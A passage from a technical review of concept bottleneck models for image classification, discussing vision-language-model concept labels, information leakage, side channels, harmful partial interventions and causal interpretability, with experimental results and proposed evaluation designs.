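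$$W_F\,(W_c f(x)) = (W_F W_c)\, f(x) = W f(x).$$

Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one. Suppose the network has a feature $r$ for redness and a feature $b$ for beak length, and the score for the word "handle" happens to be $r+b$ and the score for "record" $r-b$. If the best class score is $3r+b$, the final layer can get it by doubling the first score and adding the second. The words make no difference, as long as there are enough of them and their scores are not redundant. (The argument is exact only if the final layer can use all the scores freely. A limit on the number of weights makes some lists more useful than others.)

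High accuracy with random strings shows that a linear bottleneck's task accuracy is not evidence that its concept names are correct, though it does not show that the names are wrong. Even if the score for "yellow peel" were correct on every photograph of fruit, random strings could classify the fruit equally well, because the image features already contain the necessary information. To find out whether the score is correct, someone would have to compare it with the peel in the photographs.

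Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step inside the concept layer so that it no longer merges with the final layer. With random strings in place of concept phrases, accuracy on ImageNet100 then fell by about 25 percentage points. Task accuracy is therefore more sensitive to the list of phrases, but the model with random strings was still right about 60% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. A VLM assigns a vector to any string, and the similarity between an image and that vector varies with what the image shows. Thousands of these similarities describe an image in considerable detail, even if the strings are meaningless. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that their models still need testing for leakage.

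They also propose checking a list before training. They turn an image's 100 highest phrase scores into probabilities with a softmax and compute the entropy, which is low when a few phrases stand out and at most $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$. On ImageNet100 it averaged 3.66 for GPT-3's phrases, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. On CUB, even the human-chosen attributes averaged 4.31. This test could expose a useless list with little computation. But the lists differ in length, which affects how close together the top 100 scores are, and entropy can also be low when a VLM gives the wrong phrase a much higher score than the rest.

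### Corrections from people and machines

Correcting the concepts is a more demanding test than replacing the phrases. Skirzyński and colleagues compared human-style and machine labels for the same twelve concepts in their drawings of fictional robots. A bottleneck model trained on true labels classified 77.6% of the robots correctly, and 85.7% after a simulated user corrected every concept. A label-free model trained on CLIP's labels fell from 71.9% to 53.6% after correction, barely better than guessing between the two types of robot. The two models also differ in design, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. The fall seems to come from leakage. As described earlier, rounding such a model's scores lowers its accuracy by a similar amount. The model therefore relies on extra information in the unrounded scores, which any correction removes.

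In another test, a vision-language model supplied the corrections. About 80% of its answers were right, the same as for a simulated expert. But its corrections achieved only 11% of the improvement that perfect corrections gave, compared with 42% for the expert's. The model's mistakes were mostly about whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. The comparison is a little unfair, because knees can be impossible to see at low resolution, and the simulated expert was right about them 80% of the time regardless. Still, two labellers with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in how useful their corrections are.

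Evidence on stronger VLMs is scarce. CLIP and LLaVA-Phi3 are weak by current standards, and Debole and colleagues left out larger models partly because of their cost. A frontier model might do much better. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to propose concepts for chest x-rays and CXR-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on medical images, to label them, but the data set had no human concept labels to check the results against. The method also clusters each concept's scores into "present" and "absent" groups, which produces two groups even if none of the x-rays show the finding.

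A few human labels may help more than a better VLM. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues labelled 340 training images and used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a new image's concepts mainly from labelled images with similar vectors. The table compares the Gaussian process's concept AUC with the best of LaBo, the label-free model and VLG-CBM. Derma is a set of skin-lesion images with seven lesion types as concepts.

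| Data set | Best VLM-labelled model | 340 labels, CLIP vectors | 340 labels, DINOv3 vectors | Bottleneck with all human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Derma | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| CUB | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

DINOv3 learned from images alone and can't score how well a phrase matches an image, yet it did slightly better than CLIP. The improvement therefore seems to come from combining a few human labels with good image features, without a VLM's knowledge of language. CLIP's image vectors evidently contain much of the information about these concepts, even though its phrase scores capture it poorly. On Derma, where experts are expensive and labels would be most valuable, the models trained on VLM labels performed close to chance.

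### Asking people what they see

Even without existing labels, researchers can ask people whether a named concept is visible in the image. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) comes close to this. Volunteers judged whether the concepts in explanations from several models, including LaBo, were visually identifiable features and whether they faithfully described the image. However, the study used only images that the models had classified correctly. If a model recognises a lemon and lists the usual properties of lemons, most of them will fit the picture, whether or not the model detected them separately.

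Other studies use easier tests. In *Show and Tell* (2025), participants judged how far a group of images shared a common concept and how accurate the concepts were. The paper also reports that the top three images for five randomly chosen concepts per data set matched the concept names well, but this doesn't test images with middling scores. *CFM* includes a Mechanical Turk study of 908 concepts, in which workers saw five top images per concept. The study also included 92 random questions as controls, a useful precaution because people can often find a theme in unrelated pictures.

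In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), users consistently preferred the new model's explanations to the alternatives. But someone can prefer one of two explanations even if neither describes what is in the picture. In the same study, VLMs judged which of two descriptions had "more informative visual concepts". A VLM can judge thousands of images cheaply, but it may miss the same things as the VLM that supplied the labels.

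These designs mostly show people the concepts that a model marks as present, so they can reveal that "red shoulder" is wrong for one bird but not that the model missed a red shoulder on another.

### What agreement would have to show

To show that a VLM can replace human labellers, a study would need several people to label each image independently, without seeing the VLM's answers. Neither the people nor the VLM should know the class name. Otherwise, they could agree by describing a typical blackbird even when the photograph shows a bird that looks different. How often people agree with one another would indicate how much agreement one can reasonably expect from the VLM.

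The results should give precision and recall for each concept, since an average can hide a failure on the one that matters most, as it did with the robots' knees. They should also include the finished bottleneck model's scores, because the concept layer can introduce errors that were not in the VLM's labels. The images should include cases where a concept differs from what is usual for the class, such as those in *SUB*.

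Such a study could be much smaller than CUB. Three people labelling 300 images for 100 concepts would give 90,000 answers, about a fortieth of the number collected for CUB. But if a concept appears in one image in ten, a random 300 would contain only about 30 examples, and a measured recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Researchers could reduce this by adding images likely to contain the concept, as long as they don't choose them using only the VLM's scores, because that would leave out many of the examples the VLM misses.

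## Is extra information in a concept a fault?

Suppose a score for "red shoulder" also reveals the bird's species. Most researchers who study such leakage treat it as a defect to remove. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model with a realistic list of concepts often needs the extra information, and that designers should control where it goes instead of trying to eliminate it. Much of the disagreement is about whether a concept score is meant to explain the prediction or to let a user improve it.

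### The case for keeping it out

Almudévar and colleagues give the clearest argument for pure concepts. If a "red shoulder" score also carries information about the beak, a user who corrects the score cannot tell whether the shoulder or the beak information changed the prediction. The score's weight also reflects both features, even though its label names only the shoulder.

Almudévar and colleagues accept that removing the extra information lowers task accuracy when the concepts don't determine the label. They write that this loss "should not be viewed negatively", because it shows that predictions depend less on information outside the concepts. On this view, poor accuracy is a useful sign that the list of concepts is too short.

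Their experiments give this position some support. On AwA2, a set of animal photographs, all their models leaked little and responded about equally well to corrections. On other data, corrections sometimes made the predictions of ordinary bottleneck models worse. However, the AwA2 concepts may also nearly determine the animal, in which case corrections would work well anyway.

A little leakage can also raise task accuracy a lot, so a low leakage figure doesn't guarantee that the predictions depend on the listed concepts. With the weakest version of the penalty, the concept scores on the robot-arm images removed 10.7% of the uncertainty about an unlisted property, compared with 28.1% for an ordinary bottleneck. Task accuracy was still 92.7%, although the listed concepts alone support only about 25%.

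### Incomplete concept sets

A concept set is complete if the image has nothing more to add about the label once the true concept values are known:

$$I(Y; X \mid C) = 0.$$

If a list of concepts for classifying animals leaves out "scales", reptiles will be hard to recognise. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real lists are rarely complete, because labels are expensive and designers cannot foresee every concept a task will need. He says lists written by language models don't solve the problem, since models that use them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. Lower accuracy is only a rough sign of missing concepts, because limiting the number of weights in the final layer also reduces it.

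If the concept list is incomplete, a model that uses only pure concept values cannot be as accurate as the image allows. Espinosa Zarlenga considers that loss of accuracy unacceptable in most applications, and cites user studies in which people valued accuracy over interpretability. This is a judgement about priorities, and a hospital that must justify each decision might reasonably disagree.

His reply to the complaint about explanations is less convincing. He says that no concept-based model can fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete, so leaky models are no worse than others. But a bottleneck without leakage does explain its predictions, even bad ones, because a user can recompute each one from the concept values. Those values fail to explain only the true label, whereas the named concepts in a leaky model fail to explain both the label and the prediction.

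### Side channels and unsupervised concepts

One way to supply the missing information is through a side channel past the named concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues' hybrid model simply adds some unlabelled units $r_m$ to the bottleneck. With a linear final layer, the score of class $y$ is

$$s_y = \sum_j w_{yj}\, z_j + \sum_m v_{ym}\, r_m.$$

A side channel has an advantage over hiding the same information in the "red shoulder" score because a designer can report the two sums separately, so a user sees how much of the class score came from named concepts and how much from everything else. The named scores may still leak, since adding a side channel doesn't remove the extra information from them.

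Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, hoped that the extra units would be concepts too. They compared their model to human decisions, which draw on know-how as well as on reasons people can put into words. The model learns some concepts from labels and others without them, as a self-explaining network does, and it limits how many of the unlabelled ones are active on each image. Because the original self-explaining network was too demanding to train on large photographs, they replaced its decoder with a small network that predicts whether concept scores and image features come from the same photograph.

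On the CUB bird dataset, adding 144 unlabelled concepts to the 112 labelled ones reduced the species error from 19.9% to 17.7%, and adding 16 reduced it to 18.3%. On traffic photographs with 21 labelled concepts, adding nine extra concepts raised the average F1 for the car's actions from 0.610 to 0.658, and F1 for the labelled concepts also rose. Some of the improvement may have come from the weights, since this model computes them separately for each image, so they can carry information too.

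People would not recognise the unlabelled concepts. Saliency maps for one of them highlighted a traffic sign, the signals and the cars in front, and Sawada and Nakamura describe such concepts as entangled. They also replaced some of the labelled bird concepts with unlabelled ones. Species accuracy hardly changed, but the model did not relearn the missing human concepts. The extra units evidently provided another way to identify the birds, which makes them useful for prediction but not much help to a reader.

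### When is leakage benign?

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies the missing information without interfering with corrections. His definition splits the representation of each concept, $\hat C_i$, into a part $\bar C_i$ that a correction changes and a remainder $R_i$ that it leaves alone. In a hybrid model, the side channel serves as the remainder for every concept. Let $R$ be all the remainders together, and let the subscript $-i$ mean "all except $i$". The definition has two conditions:

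- Sufficiency: $I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$. The remainders contain nearly everything the image reveals about the label beyond the true concepts.
- Localisation: $I(Y; \bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$. The part that a correction changes adds as much information about the label as the true concept does.

Suppose four equally common species differ in whether they have a red shoulder, which is on the concept list, and a hooked beak, which is not. If the side channel records the beak and the score records the shoulder, sufficiency and localisation both hold, because each supplies one of the two bits needed to identify the species. If the side channel records the species, sufficiency still holds but localisation fails. The shoulder score then adds no information, so the final layer can ignore it and correcting it may have no effect.

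To encourage these conditions, he adds a term to the training objective that measures the task loss after every concept has been replaced with its true value:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Independent training also shows the final layer true concepts, but there it sees nothing else. Here it sees the remainders as well. If the final layer is flexible enough and corrections leave the remainders intact, the lowest possible value of this loss is

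$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model, so minimising the loss maximises the information in sufficiency. The formula doesn't enforce localisation, but Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that training produces it anyway, because networks tend to learn simple solutions. Once training inserts the true value of "red shoulder" in a fixed place, reading it from there is easier than encoding it again elsewhere.

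### A model with 22 of the 112 concepts

He tested this on an incomplete version of CUB, with 22 concepts from seven of the 28 attribute groups. He compared an independently trained bottleneck, which should leak very little, with a hybrid model that had 500 extra units and was trained with the new loss. Before any corrections, the hybrid identified 73.3% of species and the independent model 47.6%. Their concept AUCs were almost the same, at 93.7% and 93.9%. After several corrections, the hybrid was also more accurate than the independent model with every concept corrected.

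This is good evidence that corrections can still help a model despite leakage. Without the new loss, large hybrid models and several other leaky designs improved when users corrected them on the complete list but stopped improving on the incomplete one. Adding the loss made corrections help again, with similar results for scenes, animals and small photographs of objects.

The remedy works best if a correction leaves the extra information in place. In an ordinary soft bottleneck, a correction replaces the whole score, including any information that had leaked into it. On a version of AwA2 with nine of the 85 concepts, such models, when jointly trained, predicted better than independently trained ones before any correction, but their accuracy fell as users began to correct them.

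Espinosa Zarlenga also tested whether the hybrid used its concepts in the same way as the independent model. For each species, he listed the five bottleneck units with the largest weights in each model. The two models' lists shared 4.31 units on average, about as many as the lists of two independent models from different training runs (4.45), and far more than with a hybrid trained without the new loss (2.01). He asks why we would call the independent model interpretable but not the hybrid.

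Large weights on the named concepts don't show that those concepts dominate the prediction. Concept scores lie between 0 and 1, but the 500 extra units have no such limit, so a unit with a small weight can still contribute a lot if its value is large. Many small contributions can also add up. The hybrid's advantage of 26 percentage points shows that the extra units matter a great deal. Comparing the total contributions of the named concepts and the extra units to the class score would have been more informative than comparing their largest weights.

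### How a right correction can make a prediction worse

Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that benign leakage is necessary but not enough for helpful corrections, because the final layer may use the representation badly. In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, showed how badly. He is one of the paper's co-authors. For a set $S$ of corrected concepts, they define intervention harm as

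$$\eta(S) = \mathcal{R}_S - \mathcal{R}_\varnothing,$$

where $\mathcal{R}_S$ is the average task loss after the corrections and $\mathcal{R}_\varnothing$ the loss before any. Their theorem says that this harm can be as large as one likes even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency falls short by an arbitrarily small amount.

The proof builds a model that behaves this way. We can illustrate it with knees whose severity is 1 point for a bone spur plus 10 points for a cyst, where each is present in half of all knees, independently of the other. Only "bone spur" is on the concept list, and the model gets it wrong in 1% of knees. The side channel holds 0 if the model's spur score and the cyst have the same value, and 1 if they differ. The final layer works out whether there is a cyst by comparing the side channel with the spur score.

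This works well as long as nobody touches the spur score. The table shows the knees in which the model gets the spur wrong.

| Spur | Cyst | True severity | Model's spur score | Side channel | Prediction | Prediction after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| yes | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| no | yes | 10 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 11 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

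Before the correction, each prediction is off by 1 point. Afterwards, the final layer has the right value for the spur but infers the cyst incorrectly, which puts the prediction off by 10 points. The average squared error over all knees rises from 0.01 to 1. Localisation still holds exactly, because the spur score supplies one bit about severity, as the true concept does. Sufficiency nearly holds, because the side channel supplies 0.92 of the one bit that the true concept leaves out.

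The error can rise "arbitrarily" only if the label's range is unlimited. A correction changes the prediction only in the 1% of knees where the spur score was wrong, so on a severity grade from 0 to 3 the average squared error could rise by at most 0.09. The example also has only one concept, so correcting it corrects everything, and training with $L_{\text{int}}$ would penalise this model heavily. The theorem therefore shows that a model can meet both conditions and still be unsafe to correct, but not that the training loss fails.

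### Correcting only some of the concepts

Experiments with partial corrections provide the evidence against relying on $L_{\text{int}}$ alone. The loss covers only the case in which a user corrects every concept, but someone using a model with 50 concepts will probably check only a few. The final layer then receives a mixture of true and predicted values that may never occur otherwise. For example, if she changes "black wing" to present but leaves "dark wing" at absent, the values describe a bird that cannot exist.

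Verghese and colleagues add a penalty for each correction that makes the prediction worse. If $\ell_S$ is the task loss on one image after correcting the concepts in $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S,\; 0)\big].$$

The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of concepts, so training samples a few at random for each batch of images.

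They first used artificial data in which the models learned five labelled concepts but the label also depended on 2 to 15 unlabelled ones. Five concepts were few enough to check every order of correction. Without either extra loss, 84% of the orders passed through a state that was worse than making no corrections. Full corrections did more harm when the label depended more on the unlabelled concepts, which supports the view that incompleteness is a large part of the problem.

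On CUB, they made 80 lists of 50 concepts and trained three hybrid models on each, then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. The table gives averages over the lists. Harm is the rise in task loss, so a negative number means the corrections helped.

| Training | Harm, all 50 corrected | Largest harm along the way | Orders with a harmful state | Species accuracy | Concept error (mean squared) |
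|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither extra loss | 0.0198 | – | – | 77.94% | 0.1410 |
| $L_{\text{int}}$ | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.21% | 0.1558 |
| $L_{\text{int}}$ and $L_{\text{mono}}$ | – | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.11% | 0.1461 |

With $L_{\text{int}}$ alone, correcting everything was safe on average, but nearly every order of corrections was harmful at some point. Adding the second loss removed most of the remaining harm and barely reduced species accuracy, though about half of the orders still included a harmful state.

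The figure of 91.2% is less alarming than it sounds because it counts any rise in the loss above one hundred-millionth. A rise of 0.0054 lowers the probability of the right species by only about half a percent of its value, as a geometric average over photographs. However, this average can hide large drops on some photographs if the probability rises on others. The corrections also came from CUB's noisy per-image labels, so some must have replaced a right value with a wrong one.

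### Does the concept mean what its name says?

Even if both losses worked perfectly and no correction ever did harm, we would know only that the final layer makes good use of true concept values. A concept's meaning depends on how the model gets from the photograph to the score, and a correction affects only what comes after the score.

Correcting a concept's score can improve a model's predictions even when the concept doesn't have its intended meaning. Suppose a user photographs a red-winged blackbird on a fence, with no reeds in sight. The reed detector's "red shoulder" score is 0, and the model predicts a crow. She sets the score to 1, and the model correctly predicts a blackbird. Such corrections will help every time, but the score will still track reeds rather than red shoulders. A real shoulder detector would have needed no correction, so the reed detector would do better on a test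 that measures how much corrections improve predictions.

The experiments show signs of this. In the table above, training with $L_{\text{int}}$ made corrections safer but raised the concept error by about 10%. Verghese and colleagues evidently saw this danger, because they prevent their own penalty from changing the concept scores directly. Without this safeguard, a model could satisfy the penalty partly by predicting the concepts less accurately, and the concept error did rise in their artificial data.

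In another example, Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network with $L_{\text{int}}$ but no concept loss, after choosing 22 of its units to stand for the 22 bird concepts. Corrections to those units improved the network's predictions. The units also came to match their concepts to some extent, with a mean AUC of 80.8%, which he takes as a sign of localisation. This match is surprising and supports his hypothesis about simple solutions. But an AUC of 80.8% also means that, when comparing a photograph of a bird with the concept to one of a bird without it, a unit gave the higher score to the wrong bird about one time in five on average. Someone who judged the network only by its response to corrections would miss these errors.

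Espinosa Zarlenga's corrections also use CUB's species-level labels, so each one gives the final layer a clue to the species. He describes interventions partly as a way for experts to give the model hints. These hints can be useful even if they don't show that the model had learned the concept.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) separates these claims by matching each to one of three kinds of evidence: associations, interventions, and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case. Concept accuracy is an association, and a correction is an intervention on the score. Finding out what the score responds to requires an intervention on the image, such as repainting the shoulder.

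### Would the prediction change if the person had smiled?

Even perfect concepts may not be enough to answer the counterfactual questions users often want to ask. *From Black-box to Causal-box* (Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, 2025) studies predictors that receive the true concept values, so the scores contain neither mistakes nor leakage. It calls a class of models causally interpretable for a question if any two models in the class that agree on all the observable data also give the same answer to that question. Concept-based predictors do not meet this standard in general.

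In their example, a model rates how attractive a face is from three concepts: gender, smiling and high cheekbones. Smiling affects the cheekbones, which are high in 30% of people who aren't smiling and 60% of those who are. If an unsmiling person with low cheekbones had smiled in the photograph, the model's prediction would have depended on whether their cheekbones would then have been high.

The data don't settle this. Suppose that smiling is unrelated to the kind of face a person has. If a smile never lowers anyone's cheekbones, it must raise them in 30 of every 70 people whose cheekbones are otherwise low, or 43%. If it lowers them in everyone whose cheekbones are otherwise high, it must raise them in 60 of those 70, or 86%. In both cases, 30% of people who aren't smiling and 60% of people who are have high cheekbones. The usual intervention sets "smiling" to 1 and leaves the cheekbones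 low either way, which may describe a face this person would never have.

Hwang and colleagues show that a model can answer such questions if it uses only a suitable subset of the concepts. In this example, leaving out the cheekbones is enough, because smiling doesn't change a person's gender. The model then loses whatever accuracy the cheekbones provided. The designer needs to know which concepts the one in question affects, but doesn't need a full causal map. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* arranges the whole bottleneck according to a model of what causes what.

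This problem complicates the case for purity. Almudévar and colleagues say that removing extra information from a concept makes causal analyses of it valid again, but doing so removes one obstacle to valid analysis and leaves this problem unsolved.

### Tests that could settle the dispute

One way to test whether leakage makes a model less interpretable is to measure how well people predict what the model will do. Researchers could train a minimal bottleneck, an ordinary leaky one and a hybrid on the same incomplete list of concepts, then show people the concept scores and weights and ask them to predict each model's output on new images. They could also ask how the output would change after a given correction. If people did as well with the leaky models as with the minimal one, the complaint about misleading explanations would be much weaker. For the hybrid, half of the participants could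 also see how much of each class score came from the side channel, which would show whether disclosing the extra information makes up for including it.

A separate experiment should test edited images. Researchers could change a concept while holding the rest of the image fixed, then change an unlisted property while leaving the concept alone. A concept score that matches its name should respond to the first change but not the second. It would not be a fault for the side channel to respond to the second. Skirzyński and colleagues' drawings of robots would suit this experiment because a designer can choose which concepts to leave off the list.

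The corrections should also be realistic. People who can see the image but not the class name should choose which concepts to check and when to stop. The results should report the share of images on which a correction turned a right prediction into a wrong one, as well as the average. Some of the images should come from a setting where the unlisted properties no longer go with the same labels, since Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that leaked information could encourage shortcuts that fail there. If the hybrid stayed more accurate than the minimal model under these conditions, and its named scores passed the image-edit tests, there would be little reason to prefer the minimal model except where every prediction must be explained entirely by named concepts.
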